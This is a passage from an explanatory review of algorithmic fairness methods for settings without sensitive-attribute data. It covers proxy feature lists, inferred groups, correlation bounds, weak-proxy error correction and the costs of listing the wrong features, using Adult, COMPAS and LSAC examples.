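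The variable a is a hidden factor that helps to explain the listed features and the outcome. Nothing in the mathematics ties it to sex, so a developer can steer it towards that attribute only by choosing which features to list.

To find out what a contained, Zhu and Wang sorted people into two clusters by their estimated values of a and compared the clusters with people's actual sex. The AUC was 0.76, or 0.77 with the optional term. With two clusters, the AUC is the average of the share of men and the share of women placed in the correct cluster, so roughly a quarter of people were misplaced. Ceccon and colleagues' classifier reached 0.93 on Adult, but it used all the inputs and was trained on data that included sex.

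They also varied the list, keeping the rest of the method the same:

| Proxy set for sex on Adult | AUC of the inferred attribute |
|---|---|
| Age, relationship and marital status | 0.76 |
| The same list with one feature replaced at random by an irrelevant one | 0.70 |
| The single most effective feature | 0.67 |
| Three features chosen at random | 0.67 |

Zhu and Wang take these results as evidence that the method tolerates a noisy list. But a random list did as well as the best single feature, which suggests that some of the information about sex came from outside the list. The outcome label is a likely source, since the method uses it to estimate a. Men in Adult are more likely than women to earn over $50,000, and income alone would predict sex with an AUC of 0.60. If the inferred attribute is partly income, then penalising predictions that follow it also penalises accurate predictions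 of income.

Zhu and Wang's method has a clear advantage over FairRF because its proxies don't have to be columns of numbers. Their proxies also included written reviews from an anime website and a network linking bank customers with similar purchase and payment records. The network served as a proxy for age, and the inferred attribute reached an AUC of 0.73. On the same data, FairRF nearly eliminated both gaps, but it cut accuracy from 73% to 56%.

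*Fairness without the sensitive attribute via Causal Variational Autoencoder* (2021) also infers the attribute with an autoencoder, but it requires more domain knowledge because the developer must supply a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which others. The method then corrects the model by adversarial training, in which a second network is trained to recover the inferred attribute from the predictions and the main model is trained to prevent this. An expert who can name the right proxies may still get the direction of an influence wrong in the graph.

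#### A mixture model

Lin and Booth use an older statistical technique. They assume that the population consists of a fixed number of hidden groups, and that the listed features have a different distribution in each. A numerical feature follows a bell curve with a different average in each group, and a categorical feature has different probabilities for each category. The computer finds the groups with the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which repeats two steps until the estimates stop changing:

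1. In the expectation step, it uses the current estimates of each group's size and distribution to calculate every person's probability of belonging to each group.
2. In the maximisation step, it re-estimates the groups from those probabilities. Each group's new size is the average probability of belonging to it, and each group's new average for a feature is a weighted average over everyone, with the probabilities as weights.

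Suppose groups 1 and 2 currently make up 60% and 40% of applicants, and that 20% of group 1 and 70% of group 2 rent their homes. Out of every 100 applicants, 12 are renters from group 1 and 28 are renters from group 2, so a renter has a 70% chance of belonging to group 2. When the algorithm updates its estimates, it counts that renter as 0.7 of a member of group 2 and 0.3 of a member of group 1, rather than assigning them to a single group.

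Renting alone can't be used to find the groups, because the model has three unknowns (the size of one group and the share of renters in each group) and the data provide only one number, the overall share of renters. Lin and Booth show that for two groups a developer needs at least three yes-or-no features, or two categorical features with at least four categories each. They warn that even then there may be no unique answer. A list of features can therefore be too short for this method even if every feature on it is a good proxy.

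The same problem led them to change Zhao and colleagues' list for COMPAS. They dropped the score text because it contains essentially the same information as the decile score. They kept the decile score and sex, added age and crime rate, and reduced race to two categories, African and non-African.

Once it has the group probabilities, the method regresses every feature on them and keeps only the residuals, the part of each value that the estimated groups don't explain. For example, if renters from group 2 earn less on average, the method replaces each person's income with its difference from what their estimated group membership would predict. For a yes-or-no outcome, it then fits a logistic regression with a penalty on any remaining link between the predictions and the estimated groups. For a numerical outcome, it instead caps how much of the variation in the predictions the estimated groups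 may explain.

Residualisation removes predictive information along with the group difference. Lin and Booth derive a formula for how much it removes in the ideal case where the developer knows the true attribute. With two groups of equal size and a single feature, the feature loses 20% of its explanatory power when the group means differ by one standard deviation (measured within each group), and half when they differ by two. The strongest proxies therefore lose the most, whether or not they are the best predictors.

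Their simulations with categorical features show a similar pattern. When the outcome depended mainly on a feature correlated with the hidden group, tightening the penalty raised the error rate from about 10% to as much as 30%. When the outcome depended mainly on an unrelated feature, the error rate stayed between about 18% and 25%.

On real data, the groups matched the protected attribute only moderately well. The AUC was 0.70 for sex on Adult, 0.62 for race on COMPAS and 0.57 for sex on Arrhythmia, a small medical dataset. In the same comparison, FairWS did better on Adult and Arrhythmia and slightly worse on COMPAS. On Arrhythmia, the screening procedure, which picks a proxy from several candidates without any data on the attribute, chose a single electrocardiogram measurement. Groups based on that measurement separated men from women not much better than chance.

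The 0.70 on Adult is higher than one might expect, since Zhu and Wang got 0.51 with a plain Gaussian mixture on the same three features. The difference may come from how the two methods handle categories. A Gaussian mixture treats marital status as a normally distributed number, whereas Lin and Booth estimate a probability for each category.

A wrong feature causes errors from the first step, because the algorithm finds whichever grouping best fits the listed features. If those features are age, relationship and marital status, the most obvious division is probably between married and unmarried people, not between men and women. It would match sex only to the extent that one sex predominates among the married people in the data. Every later step then applies the correction to the wrong groups, and the method's own fairness measure won't detect this because it uses the same estimated groups.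 Lin and Booth acknowledge that errors in the estimate may limit the protection for the true groups.

#### Inference without a list

Some methods avoid choosing proxies. In *Practical Bias Mitigation through Proxy Sensitive Attribute Label Generation*, Chaudhari, Pandey and colleagues (2023) train a neural network on all the features to summarise each person as a list of numbers, with a training term meant to keep the summaries from simply reproducing the outcome. They then divide people into two clusters, label them favoured and unfavoured, and pass the labels to standard correction methods. On the Adult dataset, they report fairness results comparable with those from using people's actual sex.

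Two clusters could represent sex, race, age or something with no legal significance. Chaudhari and colleagues tested only sex, on a dataset where many features reveal it. Zhao and colleagues object to clustering methods because a developer who wants fairness by gender might get clusters based on race. A hand-picked list of features has its own faults, but it at least shows which attribute the developer has in mind.

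### Adjusting a feature so that it reveals less

The methods described so far leave a proxy unchanged, delete it or remove its link to an estimated group. Sharma instead proposes altering the values of a single feature just enough that no part of its range reveals membership of a protected group. His simplest example is length of credit history, which also reveals age. A lender could, for instance, record any history over 20 years as 20. Very long histories would then no longer identify older applicants, but the feature would still separate new borrowers from established ones.

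Sharma's feature adjuster learns an alteration of this kind automatically:

1. A detection test flags a feature as a proxy if some part of its range has a high enough concentration of group members.
2. The developer trains a second model, the adjuster, which takes a person's other features and produces a correction to add to the flagged one. Training minimises the highest concentration of group members in any part of the adjusted feature's range, plus a penalty on the size of the corrections.
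3. The developer trains the lending model on the other features and the adjusted feature. It never receives the original values.

Steps 1 and 2 require recorded or estimated values of the protected attribute. After training, the system can process new applicants without them.

Sharma tested the adjuster on simulated data and measured a feature's value by how much including it raised the final model's AUC. For strongly predictive features that the test had flagged, the adjusted version kept 68% to 88% of that gain when the adjuster was a neural network, and 79% to 90% when it was a set of decision trees. All the flagged features passed the test after adjustment. For weakly predictive features, the share of the gain kept varied erratically, from 39% to 137%. These figures don't mean much because the original gains were tiny and there were only three runs.

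He also used census data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The test flagged education as a proxy for belonging to the census category "some other race alone", which made up about 12% of people but 29% of those with the least education. These are some of his results, starting with the original feature:

| Version of the education feature | Highest share of the group in any part of the range | Predictive gain kept |
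|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29% | 100% |
| Adjusted, large penalty on corrections | 24% | 89% |
| Adjusted, medium penalty | 16% | 77% |
| Adjusted, small penalty | 14% | 51% |
| Random noise added | 26% | 11% |
| Removed | 11% | 0% |

The adjusted versions are clearly better than adding noise, which made the feature useless long before it hid group membership. But the possible gain was small, because removing education altogether lowered the final model's AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887. The medium setting therefore recovered less than one point of AUC.

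A more basic objection is that the final model could undo the correction. The correction is a function of the person's other features, all of which the final model receives, so a flexible enough model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original values. Although the adjusted feature reveals less about the protected group by itself, the inputs together contain exactly as much information about the group as before. This may partly explain why so much predictive value survives. Sharma says that the method addresses only simple proxies.

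Adjusting a feature that isn't a proxy does fairly little harm here. Three of the six simulated settings involved features that the test hadn't flagged, and adjusting them anyway preserved 77% to 102% of their value when they were strongly predictive. Missing a proxy is more serious, because it enters the final model unadjusted and the adjuster also uses it to compute corrections.

Sharma discloses that his employer, Upstart, runs a lending marketplace, funded the research and has patent applications pending on some of the methods. These interests are a reason to want results from other researchers, preferably on real loan applications, before relying on the percentages.

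### What each method assumes about the list

A developer who has no data on the real attribute can't check the list of chosen features against it, so each of these methods depends on assumptions about what the list contains.

| Method | Assumption about the list | What the final model receives | Data on the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal or muting | It includes every important proxy, and the model can do without all of them | Nothing from the listed features | Not needed for a hand-made list |
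| FairRF | Every feature on it tracks the attribute, including those the predictions follow least | The listed features unaltered | Not needed |
| FairWS | Features not on it reveal nothing about the attribute | The listed features unaltered | Not needed |
| Lin and Booth's mixture model | The listed features divide people mainly by the attribute, and there are enough of them to find the groups | Residuals and estimated group membership | Not needed |
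| Sharma's feature adjuster | No single feature left off it is a proxy | An altered version of each listed feature | Needed in training, though estimates will do |

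## How strongly a feature must track the attribute

Zhao and colleagues justify FairRF's penalty with a theorem about correlations. The theorem gives useful protection only if a proxy tracks the attribute almost perfectly, and none of the features they measured tracks it nearly that closely.

### A theorem about angles

The proof treats each variable as an arrow. Each person's age, minus the average and divided by the standard deviation, is one coordinate of the age arrow. The predictions and the attribute S, coded as 0 or 1, become arrows in the same way. The correlation between two variables is the cosine of the angle between their arrows, so the arrows of perfectly correlated variables point the same way and those of uncorrelated variables are at right angles.

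Suppose the proxy is at an angle α to S, and training brings the predictions to within an angle δ of perpendicular to the proxy. According to the theorem, the predictions are then within α + δ of perpendicular to S. If both angles are close to zero, the predictions are almost uncorrelated with S.

A globe with the proxy at the North Pole shows what happens when α is large. Predictions uncorrelated with the proxy must lie on the equator, but they can be anywhere on it. A very strong proxy puts S near the pole, far from every point on the equator. If the proxy's correlation with S is 0.58, S is about 55 degrees from the pole and only 35 degrees from the nearest point on the equator. Predictions at that point have a correlation of 0.815 with S.

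The same limit follows from a little algebra. Write r for the correlation of the proxy f with S, and scale every variable to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Then split S into a part that follows f and a remainder h that is uncorrelated with f:

S = r f + √(1 − r²) h

If the predictions are uncorrelated with f, only the second part can contribute to their correlation with S, so that correlation can't exceed √(1 − r²). It reaches this maximum when the predictions follow h exactly.

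| Correlation of the proxy with S | Example | Highest possible correlation of the predictions with S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Age and sex, Adult | 0.999 |
| 0.27 | Score and race, COMPAS | 0.963 |
| 0.58 | Relationship and sex, Adult | 0.815 |
| 0.90 | None reported | 0.436 |
| 0.995 | None reported | 0.100 |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing at the correlations found in the benchmark data. Even a correlation of 0.9 allows a substantial link with S, and a feature with a correlation of 0.995 would be practically a copy of the missing column.

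The table also assumes that the penalty removes all correlation between the predictions and the proxy. The LessWrong forum post *when is correlation transitive* proves the limit for cases where some correlation remains. If the predictions kept a correlation of 0.1 with the relationship feature, the ceiling would rise from 0.815 to 0.87.

### Several proxies together

Predictions that are uncorrelated with every listed feature are also uncorrelated with any weighted sum of those features, including the best linear predictor of S, which comes from regressing S on all of them. The R² of that regression replaces r², so the ceiling for a set of features is √(1 − R²). Keeping the ceiling below 0.1 requires an R² above 0.99.

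Zhao and colleagues' version for several features uses only the strongest proxy, and they note that the resulting range is usually not tight. The difference can be large for a complex proxy, even one made of only two features. Suppose each feature has a correlation of 0.3 with S, and the two have a correlation of −0.8 with each other. Either one alone gives a ceiling of 0.95. Together they predict S with an R-squared of 0.9, which lowers the ceiling to 0.32.

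Adding weak proxies usually helps much less. If the four Adult features in Zhao and colleagues' case study were uncorrelated with one another, their combined R-squared would be 0.36 and the ceiling would be 0.80, only slightly below the ceiling for relationship alone. The guarantee also applies only to features that the penalty acts on. FairRF gave relationship a weight of zero, and the two features that received all the weight would give a ceiling of about 0.99.

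All these ceilings assume that the model's other inputs can reproduce the part of S that the proxies miss. If the best possible prediction of S from all the inputs explains only a share T of the variation in S, the ceiling drops to √(T − R²). This is because the model's predictions can't correlate with any part of S that can't be predicted from the inputs. If T were 0.5 on Adult, removing all correlation with relationship would limit the correlation with sex to 0.40.

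A fairly weak set of proxies can therefore still give a good guarantee, as long as the other inputs add little information about S beyond what the proxies already provide. This is hard to use in practice, though, because a developer without data on S can't calculate T or R-squared.

### From a correlation to a gap

A correlation is easier to judge as a demographic parity gap. For a gap in average scores, the conversion is exact:

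Gap = correlation × (standard deviation of the scores) / (standard deviation of S)

If a share p of people belong to one group, the standard deviation of S is √(p(1 − p)). The lender in the earlier example had 200 applicants from group A and 100 from group B, so p is one third and the standard deviation is 0.47. If its scores have a standard deviation of 0.20, a correlation of 0.815 would mean a gap of 0.35 between the groups' average scores, and a correlation of 0.1 a gap of 0.04.

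### Measured results are better than the guarantee

A method with a weak guarantee can still work well in practice. Zhao and colleagues compared FairRF with the unmitigated model and with a model that applied the same kind of penalty to the real attribute. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Dataset and gap | Unmitigated model | FairRF | Penalty on the real attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 0.089 | 0.066 | 0.058 |
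| Adult, equal opportunity | 0.046 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| COMPAS, demographic parity | 0.171 | 0.143 | 0.122 |
| COMPAS, equal opportunity | 0.242 | 0.166 | 0.154 |
| LSAC, demographic parity | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| LSAC, equal opportunity | 0.042 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

FairRF narrowed all six gaps. In five rows, it achieved between 57% and 86% of the improvement that came from penalising the real attribute, and in the other it achieved a larger one. It also lost two to three times as much accuracy. On Adult, for instance, accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points with FairRF and by 1.1 with the penalty on sex itself.

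The results are good partly because the worst case is unusual, since the predictions would have to correlate with exactly the part of S that the proxy misses. *when is correlation transitive* also works out an average case, in which the three variables are otherwise random and the expected correlation between the first and third is the product of their correlations with the second. Relationship has a correlation of 0.41 with income and 0.58 with sex, so predictions that followed income would have a correlation of about 0.24 with sex through relationship. The same calculation for age gives 0.005. By this estimate, penalising relationship would help a great deal, but penalising age would do almost nothing.

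However, trained predictions aren't random. A comment under the post recommends the product only for someone who knows nothing else about the variables. A developer who knows why a feature is connected with S should be able to do better.

A less encouraging explanation is that FairRF penalises covariance, which a model can reduce by moving all its predictions closer to their average. By the conversion formula, this narrows the gap in average scores between any two groups, even if the proxies are unrelated to those groups. This might be why the method narrowed the gaps between the sexes on LSAC with proxies as unpromising as race, year and residence. Zhao and colleagues don't report the spread of the predictions, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the choice of proxies.

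### What zero correlation misses

Even if scores have zero correlation with S itself, this only makes the groups' average scores equal. Lenders usually approve people who score above a cut-off. Suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The averages are equal, but a cut-off of 0.6 would approve half of group B and nobody from group A.

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, show that this is a practical problem for methods that limit covariance, even with data on the real attribute. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the covariance, but it can push many more people over the cut-off in one group than in the other. When they trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult dataset, tightening the limit didn't affect the demographic parity gap for the most flexible ones. Their explanation is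 that a flexible model can satisfy the limit by changing its scores for a few people while leaving most decisions unchanged.

FairRF's scores are probabilities between 0 and 1, so a few people can't shift the covariance as far as they could if scores were unbounded. But Zhao and colleagues got their main results with a neural network, a flexible model, and measured gaps in average scores. Their results don't show whether the gap in approvals narrowed as much as the gap in average scores.

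Correlation with a proxy can also miss curved patterns. A model that favours applicants in their forties over younger and older ones might make predictions that are uncorrelated with age but still depend heavily on it. Categories are easier, because a developer can give each value of the relationship feature its own yes-or-no column. Predictions that are uncorrelated with every column must have the same average in every category.

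A model with no demographic parity gap can still have an equal opportunity gap. Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A and 30 of 100 in group B would repay a loan. The lender approves 45 people from each group, so the demographic parity gap is zero. If all 45 people approved from group A would repay, and the 45 approved from group B include all 30 who would, the approval rate among people who would repay is 75% in group A and 100% in group B. To control the equal opportunity gap, a developer has to apply the penalty only to people with a positive outcome, and the proxy has to track S among those people.

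### Independence from a best guess

A stricter approach is to guess each person's attribute and make the predictions independent of the guess, so that they have the same distribution in both guessed groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) proves that this doesn't guarantee independence from the real attribute, even if the guess is the best possible from the model's inputs.

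Their counterexample has two groups of equal size and a single feature x, which is also the outcome to predict:

- In the first group, 80% of people have values of x spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and the other 20% are between 0.75 and 1.
- In the second group, 60% are between 0.5 and 0.75, and 40% are between 0.75 and 1.

The best guess is that people with x up to 0.5 belong to the first group and everyone else to the second. This is right for 90% of people. To make the scores independent of the guess, the model adds 0.3 to x for people it assigns to the first group and subtracts 0.2 from x for everyone else. The scores in both guessed groups are then spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.8.

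The real groups' scores still differ. The model correctly assigns 80 of every 100 people in the first group, and half of those 80 score above 0.55. It assigns the other 20 to the second group, and all of them score above 0.55 because their values of x were already high. So 60% of the first group score above 0.55, compared with 40% of the second. A lender using that cut-off would have a demographic parity gap of 0.20, although the model's guesses were 90% accurate and had a correlation of 0.82 with the real attribute.

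Turning probabilities into a guess causes much of the trouble. Someone with x above 0.75 has a one-in-three chance of belonging to the first group, but the model treats that person as certain to belong to the second. If the probability were calculated from all the model's inputs, predictions independent of it would also be independent of the real attribute. Generali Lince and colleagues' method uses such probabilities, but estimating them requires data on the attribute from some source.

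In a second counterexample, a model is fair when it receives the real attribute, with half of each group scoring at least 0.625. When it receives the best guess of the attribute instead, 25% of one group and 50% of the other reach that score. Generali Lince and colleagues think the assumptions under which a proxy would work are often too strong to hold in practice.

### The case for weak proxies

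Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022), a different team from the Zhu and Wang who designed FairWS, are more optimistic in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*. Their proxies are classifiers that predict the attribute, and they agree that using these predictions directly can mislead. When they predicted race from surnames on COMPAS, a model with a real gap of more than 0.10 appeared to have a gap of only 0.02.

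Their solution is to estimate how often the guesses are wrong and correct the measured gap. The simplest case has two groups and assumes that, within each real group, the errors are unrelated to the model's predictions. Then:

Measured gap = real gap × (1 − e₁ − e₂)

Here e₁ is the share of people labelled as group A who really belong to group B, and e₂ is the share of people labelled as group B who really belong to group A. If these are 25% and 35%, a real gap of 0.20 is measured as 0.08, and dividing by 1 − e₁ − e₂, or 0.4, recovers the real gap.

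Errors of this kind can only make a gap look smaller. Wang and colleagues warn that a poor proxy can also exaggerate a model's bias, but they must be referring to other kinds of error. If the measured gap is exactly zero, the real gap is also zero, as long as the proxy is better than chance. This rule does not apply to the counterexample because all the people the model misassigned had high values of x.

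To estimate the error rates without data on the attribute, Zhu and colleagues count how often three proxies agree. Three yes-or-no guesses can form eight patterns, and the frequencies of these patterns are enough to solve for the group sizes and the error rates. Two proxies aren't enough. The method gives the exact gap, apart from sampling error, under two conditions:

- Each proxy is better than a random guess.
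- Among people who really belong to the same group, the proxies' guesses are independent of one another and have the same error rates.

The method can estimate separate error rates for people with positive and negative predictions, so in theory the errors may depend on the predictions.

The test on COMPAS used three classifiers that infer race from names, with an average accuracy of 69%. Across seven models, uncorrected estimates of the demographic parity gap were off by 41% to 51% of the true gap. A correction with one set of error rates reduced this to between 11% and 31%. Estimating separate rates for positive and negative predictions left larger errors, of 15% to 45%. The more accurate correction therefore assumed that the proxies' errors were unrelated to the models' predictions, an assumption the full method was meant to avoid.

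The second condition is also doubtful here, since three classifiers that all read names will probably make many of the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues suggest training the proxies on different data and checking their independence with a chi-squared test. But two proxies for race should agree more often than chance simply because both track race, so without data on race, the test can't show whether their mistakes are independent.

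Zhu and colleagues also trained a model to recognise smiles in CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, while limiting its demographic parity gap between men and women. Using noisy guesses of gender directly left a gap of 0.058. With their correction, the gap was between 0.015 and 0.045, depending on the software used to simulate the extra proxies, compared with 0.021 using people's recorded gender. Accuracy was also slightly higher with the correction. These are good results, but the noise was added at random, which made the errors unusually easy to correct.

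They prefer weak proxies for privacy reasons. If a developer flips each guess with a probability of 0.4, seeing the guess can change the odds that someone belongs to a group by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. This is a privacy level of 0.41 under differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what data reveal about a person. Seeing three independent guesses could change the odds by a factor of up to 3.4, so storing all three weakens the protection.

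Weak proxies also make measurement less precise. With two equal groups and guesses that are right 60% of the time, the measured gap is a fifth of the real one. Multiplying the measured gap by five corrects this but also multiplies the sampling error by five, so the developer needs roughly 25 times as many people for the same precision.

The two positions differ mainly in their assumptions about a proxy's errors. Zhao and colleagues' theorem assumes nothing about the part of S that the proxy misses, so it must allow for the worst case and requires nearly perfect tracking. Zhu and colleagues assume that the proxies' errors are independent of one another, which lets them measure and correct for those errors. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that independence, since it links errors in estimated race to geography and socioeconomic conditions,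 which could affect several proxies at once.

A hand-picked list of ordinary features is even less likely to meet Zhu and colleagues' conditions. In the Adult dataset, relationship and marital status both depend on whether a person is married, so guesses of sex based on each would often be wrong about the same people. Age, the third feature on the list, predicts sex barely better than chance.

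## When the list includes a feature it should not

A feature can end up on a proxy list by mistake for one of three reasons:

- It doesn't track the protected attribute in the developer's data. An example is age on Zhao and colleagues' list for sex on Adult.
- It tracks the attribute but is a legitimate ground for the decision. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell variant. The result correlates with race, but a doctor who wants to predict sickle-cell anaemia obviously needs it.
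- It tracks a different protected attribute. Zhao and colleagues list sex as a proxy for race on COMPAS, and race as a proxy for sex on LSAC.

### A feature that does not track the attribute

A feature can be a good proxy in one population and useless in another. Tschantz imagines a feature whose correlation with a protected attribute is absent in the world as a whole, strong in the United States, absent in Georgia and strong in Atlanta. A company that sells a hiring tool worldwide, but has most of its customers in Atlanta, would struggle to decide whether to list it. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, describe a starker case from a German credit dataset that contains no single women who borrowed to buy a car. Anyone in the data who is single and borrowed for a car must therefore be a man, but a lender that applied this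 rule to new applicants would soon mistake single women for men.

Listing an irrelevant feature can make a model less accurate, and it can also increase bias. Zhao and colleagues recommend only a small penalty on weakly related features, because a large penalty does little for fairness and may add noise to the predictions.

Suppose a lender scores applicants by adding two features, q and f. The first, q, is the steadiness of their income, which has a variance of 1 and nothing to do with their group. The second, f, is a rating of their neighbourhood, which equals S plus random noise. S and the noise each have a variance of 1, so f has a variance of 2. The developer wrongly believes that steady income tracks group membership, and corrects for q but not for f. The score changes from q + f to f alone:

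Correlation of q + f with S = 1 / √3 = 0.577

Correlation of f with S = 1 / √2 = 0.707

The numerator of each fraction is the score's covariance with S, which stays at 1 because only f contains S. The denominator is the score's standard deviation, which shrinks when q is removed. The fraction therefore grows, because steady income had been diluting the effect of the neighbourhood rating.

The effect on approvals can be large. Suppose the two groups are the same size, S is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and q and the noise follow bell curves. If the lender approves the top half of applicants, it approves 76% of one group and 24% of the other using the original score, and 84% and 16% using the corrected score. The demographic parity gap therefore grows from 0.52 to 0.68. The gap in average scores is 2 in both cases, so a developer who measured only that gap would see no change.

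Adding f to the list might not solve the problem, because FairRF gives more weight to whichever listed feature the predictions follow less closely, which in this example is q. Results on real data may be less bad, since FairRF narrowed the gaps on average even with randomly chosen lists. Lin and Booth warn that irrelevant features also harm methods that infer the attribute, by making the estimated groups more variable without making them more accurate.

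### A feature that is a legitimate ground for the decision

The University of California, Berkeley once admitted a smaller share of female applicants than of male applicants. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) recounts the explanation that women had applied to more competitive departments. After adjustment for department, women had a slightly higher chance of admission than men.

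Department choice is correlated with sex, so it could easily end up on a proxy list. Suppose one department admits 60% of applicants and another admits 20%, and each treats men and women alike. If 80 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women apply to the less competitive department, the university admits 52 men and 32 women. A correction that treats department as a proxy would push both departments towards the same admission rate, which is 42% if the total stays the same. At that rate, men and women would be admitted equally often, but the more competitive department would have to admit 38 people instead of 18.

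Kilbertus and colleagues analyse such cases with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. They call a feature a resolving variable if the protected attribute influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory, as with department choice. They call it a proxy if the attribute influences it and people think it should not affect the prediction, as with a person's name. Tschantz finds this definition too narrow, because a proxy need not be an effect of the attribute. For example, an employer that wants to avoid high healthcare costs might favour applicants willing to gather shopping carts, since good health makes people cheaper to insure and more willing to do the work.

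Many features will be labelled neither as proxies nor as resolving variables. On what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's view, any influence of the attribute on the prediction is a problem unless it passes through a resolving variable. On the benevolent view, any influence is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A developer who works from a proxy list takes the benevolent view, and needs a positive reason to list each feature.

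Labelling a legitimate feature as a proxy can turn a qualification into a disadvantage. Kilbertus and colleagues' procedure removes a proxy's influence, including its indirect influence through other features. Suppose a lender labels education as a proxy, each year of education raises income by $3,000, and the score gives one point for every $1,000 of income. To cancel the indirect influence, the procedure subtracts three points for each year of education. If two applicants have the same income, the better educated one therefore gets the lower score.

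#### Why data cannot settle the label

Data can't show whether a feature is a proxy or a resolving variable, mainly because calling it one or the other is a moral judgement. On a causal graph, the path from race to postcode to loan approval has the same structure as the path from sex to department to admission. People object to the first path and accept the second for reasons that aren't in the graph.

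Tschantz describes an attempt by Kraemer and colleagues to replace the judgement with a measurement. They count a feature as a proxy only if the protected attribute is more strongly associated with the outcome than the feature is. This rule sensibly does not count the sickle-cell test as a proxy for race, because the test predicts the disease much better than race does. The rule works less well on Adult, where it does not count relationship as a proxy for sex, even though one of the column's values is "Husband", because relationship has a correlation of 0.41 with income and sex has a correlation of only about 0.22.

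Even if everyone agrees on the labels, data may not show whether a prediction is discriminatory. Kilbertus and colleagues prove this with two imaginary worlds that produce identical data:

- In one world, group membership S affects a feature X₁, and X₁ alone determines each person's chance of a good outcome.
- In the other, S affects the outcome directly and the outcome affects a feature X₂. X₁ is just X₂ plus S, so it includes a bonus of 1 for one group and a deduction of 1 for the other.

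The odds of a good outcome are e^(2X₁) in both worlds, so X₁ is the best possible score in both. In the world where X₁ determines the outcome, these odds are true by assumption. In the other world, group membership gives odds of e^(2S) and the evidence from X₂ multiplies them by e^(2X₂), which gives e^(2X₁) because X₁ = S + X₂. If people accept X₁ as a resolving variable, using it is fair in the first world. In the second, using it amounts to adding group membership to X₂, and no statistical test on the data could distinguish the two worlds.

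The proof works only if the bonus exactly matches the strength of the evidence that group membership gives about the outcome. Researchers often rule out such coincidences with an assumption called faithfulness, which lets them tell some graphs apart using data alone. Kilbertus and colleagues respond that violations of faithfulness arise naturally when people design predictors. This is plausible, because a designer who combines group membership with other evidence as accurately as possible will produce this match.

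#### Legitimate features and past discrimination

A feature exempted as legitimate may still carry the effects of past discrimination. *Fairness Under Feature Exemptions* (Dutta, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the US Equal Pay Act, which allows differences in pay between men and women that seniority or merit can explain. If a company refused to hire women until ten years ago, no woman there has more than ten years' seniority. Treating seniority as a legitimate reason for pay differences then allows that refusal to lower women's pay today.

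The label is also open to abuse. Dutta and colleagues propose a measure of the disparity that a model's legitimate, or "critical," features can't account for. They require that the measure never rise when someone moves another feature into the critical category, and that it be zero if every feature is critical. A company could therefore eliminate its measured bias by labeling enough features critical.

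Dutta and colleagues argue for exemptions because some jobs require certain abilities. Firefighters must be able to carry people out of burning buildings, and a fire service that ignored weightlifting ability because it correlates with sex would hire people who couldn't. In a case study, they found that penalising all dependence on the protected attribute greatly reduced the weight of the critical feature. They propose letting a critical feature keep its influence and using other features, such as reference letters, only to the extent that those features add no disparity. But an employer can't simply declare a feature critical. In *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer because its aptitude tests were not related to the job.

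This reply is convincing for weightlifting, because anyone can see why firefighters need it without looking at past hiring decisions. It is less convincing for credit scores, because lenders' main evidence that they need the scores is repayment data, and people lenders refused in the past had fewer chances to build a good record.

As a middle course, Sonna and Grastien suggest keeping the feature but interpreting it differently for each group. People with equal aptitude would then get equal decisions, even if their aptitude shows up differently in their records. This requires knowing how aptitude shows up in each group and which group each person belongs to, so it isn't much use to a developer who doesn't have data on group membership.

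### A feature that tracks a different protected attribute

Using one protected attribute as a proxy for another can help one group a little while greatly harming another. Suppose a court has equal numbers of white and black defendants, and 80% of the white defendants and 85% of the black defendants are men. The correlation between sex and race is then 0.07, as in the COMPAS dataset. If a model predicts an average reoffending risk of 50% for men and 30% for women, the difference in the share of men adds one percentage point to the gap in predicted risk between the racial groups.

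To remove that point by penalising sex, the model would have to predict the same average risk for men and women, which would be 46.5% if the overall average stayed the same. Women's average predicted risk would rise by 16.5 points to narrow the racial gap by one point, and some women might stay in jail as a result.

The LSAC list wrongly includes race. Penalising race may well narrow the gap between racial groups, which a law school might welcome, but it is an unreliable way to make a model treat men and women equally.

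The Adult list would be awkward for a US lender, because credit law protects age and marital status as well as sex. A lender that wants to treat all these groups fairly would do better to draw up a separate list for each attribute and check how each correction affects the other groups.

### How much accuracy a wrong feature costs

The loss of accuracy depends mainly on how much the outcome depends on the feature, as Lin and Booth's simulations with categorical features showed. They simulated 1,000 people in two hidden groups with three yes-or-no features. The first feature was present in 10% of one group and 40% of the other, so its correlation with group membership was 0.35. The second was present in 90% and 70%. The third was present in half of each group, so it was unrelated to membership. They tried fairness penalties of increasing strength on two different outcomes, with 20 runs for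 each.

| Main influence on the outcome | Error rate across penalties | Gap between the estimated groups |
|---|---|---|
| First feature, which tracks the group | About 0.10 to 0.30 | About 0.5 to 0.8 |
| Third feature, which does not | About 0.18 to 0.25 | No more than 0.5 |

Even the strongest penalty on the main predictor left a large gap between the groups. If the first feature were a legitimate ground for the decision, most of the loss of accuracy would result from listing it by mistake.

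A developer can estimate in advance how much accuracy will be lost by listing a feature, because measuring how much the outcome depends on the feature requires no data on the protected attribute. It is much harder to find out whether listing the feature is a mistake.

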